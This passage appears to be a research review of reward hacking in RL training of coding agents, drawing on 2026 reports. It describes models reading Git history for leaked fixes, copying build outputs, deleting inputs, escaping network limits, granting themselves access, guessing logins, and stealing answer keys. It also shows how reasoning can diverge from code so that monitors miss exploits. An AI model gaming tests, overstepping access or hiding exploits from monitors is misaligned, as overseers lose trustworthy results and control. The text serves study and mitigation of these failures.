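The researchers' preferred explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. Writing about an exploit is unlikely under the reference model, so it incurs a larger penalty. If the model can write the exploit without first reasoning about it, that reasoning adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. Training then shifts the reasoning back towards honest problem-solving, while the reward keeps the exploit in the code.

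Two further experiments support this. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and code. In the other experiment, the full penalty stayed in place, but the model also lost 0.5 reward if its reasoning didn't match its code, compared with the 4 it earned for passing the tests. This made the reasoning match the code. In a separate test without training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always come up with known exploits without writing any reasoning.

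A judge that relies on the reasoning to count honest solutions and exploits in a large run could record a rollout as honest when its code is an exploit. A KL penalty would make that error more common, so the exploit share would seem to fall when only the reasoning had changed.

### The answer in the Git history

The most common loophole in developers' 2026 reports is a leaked answer. Many coding tasks come from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. If the model's copy of the repository still includes later commits, the model can look up the fix instead of working it out, and its patch will pass the tests.

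Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes a curve of such attempts during reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B. The company searched the rollouts for keywords such as "git log --all", a command that lists the history of every branch. Keyword searches are an easy way to track a known exploit, but they count attempts whether or not they succeed, and they would also count looking at the history for ordinary programming reasons. Xiaomi then removed the later commits from its training environments.

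Other developers found the same loophole by reading their models' rollouts. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes models that searched the full history, connected to the original repository, or looked for the fix on public hosting sites. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model also copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder. Both teams cleaned the repositories and protected the tests from changes during rollouts.

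*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every frontier coding model tested still tried to find leaked answers in a hardened environment with the history removed. The models usually started with an honest attempt and tried to search the history once that attempt stalled. Some of the models in *Countdown-Code* also treated cheating as a last resort.

### Rates and what they count

Two more reports from 2026 give exploit rates. One is the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The other is *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models. The rates measure different things:

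| Report | Exploits counted | Judge | Honest solutions to the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Git-history commands during training | Keyword search | Not in the curve |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Confirmed exploits in under 2% of training rollouts | Language model that compares rollouts for one task | Compared by the judge, but no separate rate |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Getting around network limits: tried in 0.05% of training episodes, successful in 0.01% | Claude Opus 4.6, with review by researchers | No rate |
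| *K2-Horizon* | 24 of 500 passing attempts, after training | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |

Anthropic's figures come from several hundred thousand sampled transcripts. The model sometimes reached the internet from a restricted environment and downloaded data that let it skip the assigned work. A wider category of behavior, in which the model gave itself more access after being blocked, appeared in about 0.2% of episodes.

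These rates are averages over all kinds of task. If only one episode in a thousand offered a usable way around the network limits, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the model tried in half of those episodes. Anthropic says that attempts were rare even where they could have helped, but the average can't show how rare, or whether they became more common during training.

The *K2-Horizon* audit comes closest to measuring the exploit share used in the theory, because it sorts the passing attempts at each task into honest solutions and exploits. The overall exploit share was 4.8%. In one case, the model deleted its own input file and then found the task's official test on GitHub.

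All 24 exploits occurred on ten of the 89 tasks. The model attempted each task eight times, so exploits made up 30% of its attempts on those ten. At most two of the ten could have had exploits in all eight attempts, so the finished model mixed exploits with other outcomes on at least eight. If the judge was right, this is direct evidence that a large model can keep both exploits and other strategies for the same task. But the audit took place after training, so it doesn't show whether the mixture was stable or whether training ended before one strategy replaced the others.

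Xiaomi's 2% limit could still mean up to 500 confirmed exploits in a step of 25,000 rollouts. The judge confirmed an exploit only when it found evidence of a leaked or outside answer, so exploits that relied on weak tests could have gone uncounted.

### Changing the run while measuring it

Xiaomi also used the judge in training, where it changed the reward of a confirmed exploit from 1 to 0 before the trainer computed the group's average. The earlier example had three honest solutions, one exploit and twelve failures. Without the correction, each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75, before any division by the standard deviation. With it, the exploit has −0.19 and each honest solution has +0.81. When no other rollout passes, the correction only stops training from reinforcing the exploit, so it discourages exploits only on tasks that the model sometimes solves honestly.

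Xiaomi took other measures too. It had already trained the model on examples in which the model noticed and corrected its own exploits. It also cut off network access, told the model not to look up solutions, and removed leaked answers from the environments. Before training, a separate "hack agent" searched the environments for loopholes and found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in earlier runs. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi kept making repairs until the agent found none.

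The exploit rate stayed low, but any of these measures could have been responsible. Xiaomi also compared smaller runs with and without the judge. Without it, the model increasingly used workarounds such as hiding errors and relaxing checks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting for exploits, because the same judge also moved reward from poorly written solutions to better ones.

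Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes another loophole found during training. Some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related exploits then appeared in environments that weren't part of training, which suggests that updates on the faulty tasks affected behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic checked every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future runs. Because this fix came after the run, there is no record of how the same policy would have changed once guessing stopped earning reward.

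None of these repairs reliably shows how quickly loopholes can be closed. Xiaomi plots the share of exploitable environments by round of cleanup, so the plot doesn't show how many training steps a loophole survived. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove faulty environments. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning work.

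### From occurrence to cause

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran something closer to a full-scale experiment. They deliberately trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them. In simulated security tests, it also attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the starting model never did.

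This is good evidence that exploitable environments can produce exploits in a large model, and that the effects can reach well beyond the training tasks. But the study was designed to show the consequences of exploiting, so we can't tell from it whether exploits won because honest attempts failed too often, because the exploits were common at the start, or because one exploit worked on many tasks.

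Outside observers face the same difficulty with finished models. *Coding or Cheating?* attributes the search for leaked answers to earlier training in environments that leaked them. That is plausible, because many developers have found this leak. But a model that learned to be persistent on honest tasks might also search the history after its first attempt failed, and observers can't tell from its behaviour on a benchmark which kind of training it had.

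A developer could test the cause within an ordinary run by closing a newly found loophole in a random half of the affected environments. Counting honest solutions, exploits and failures separately in each half would show how quickly exploits fall once they no longer earn reward, and whether honest solutions replace them. If exploits also fell where the loophole was still open, the difference in timing between the halves would help measure how much updates on one task change behaviour on another.
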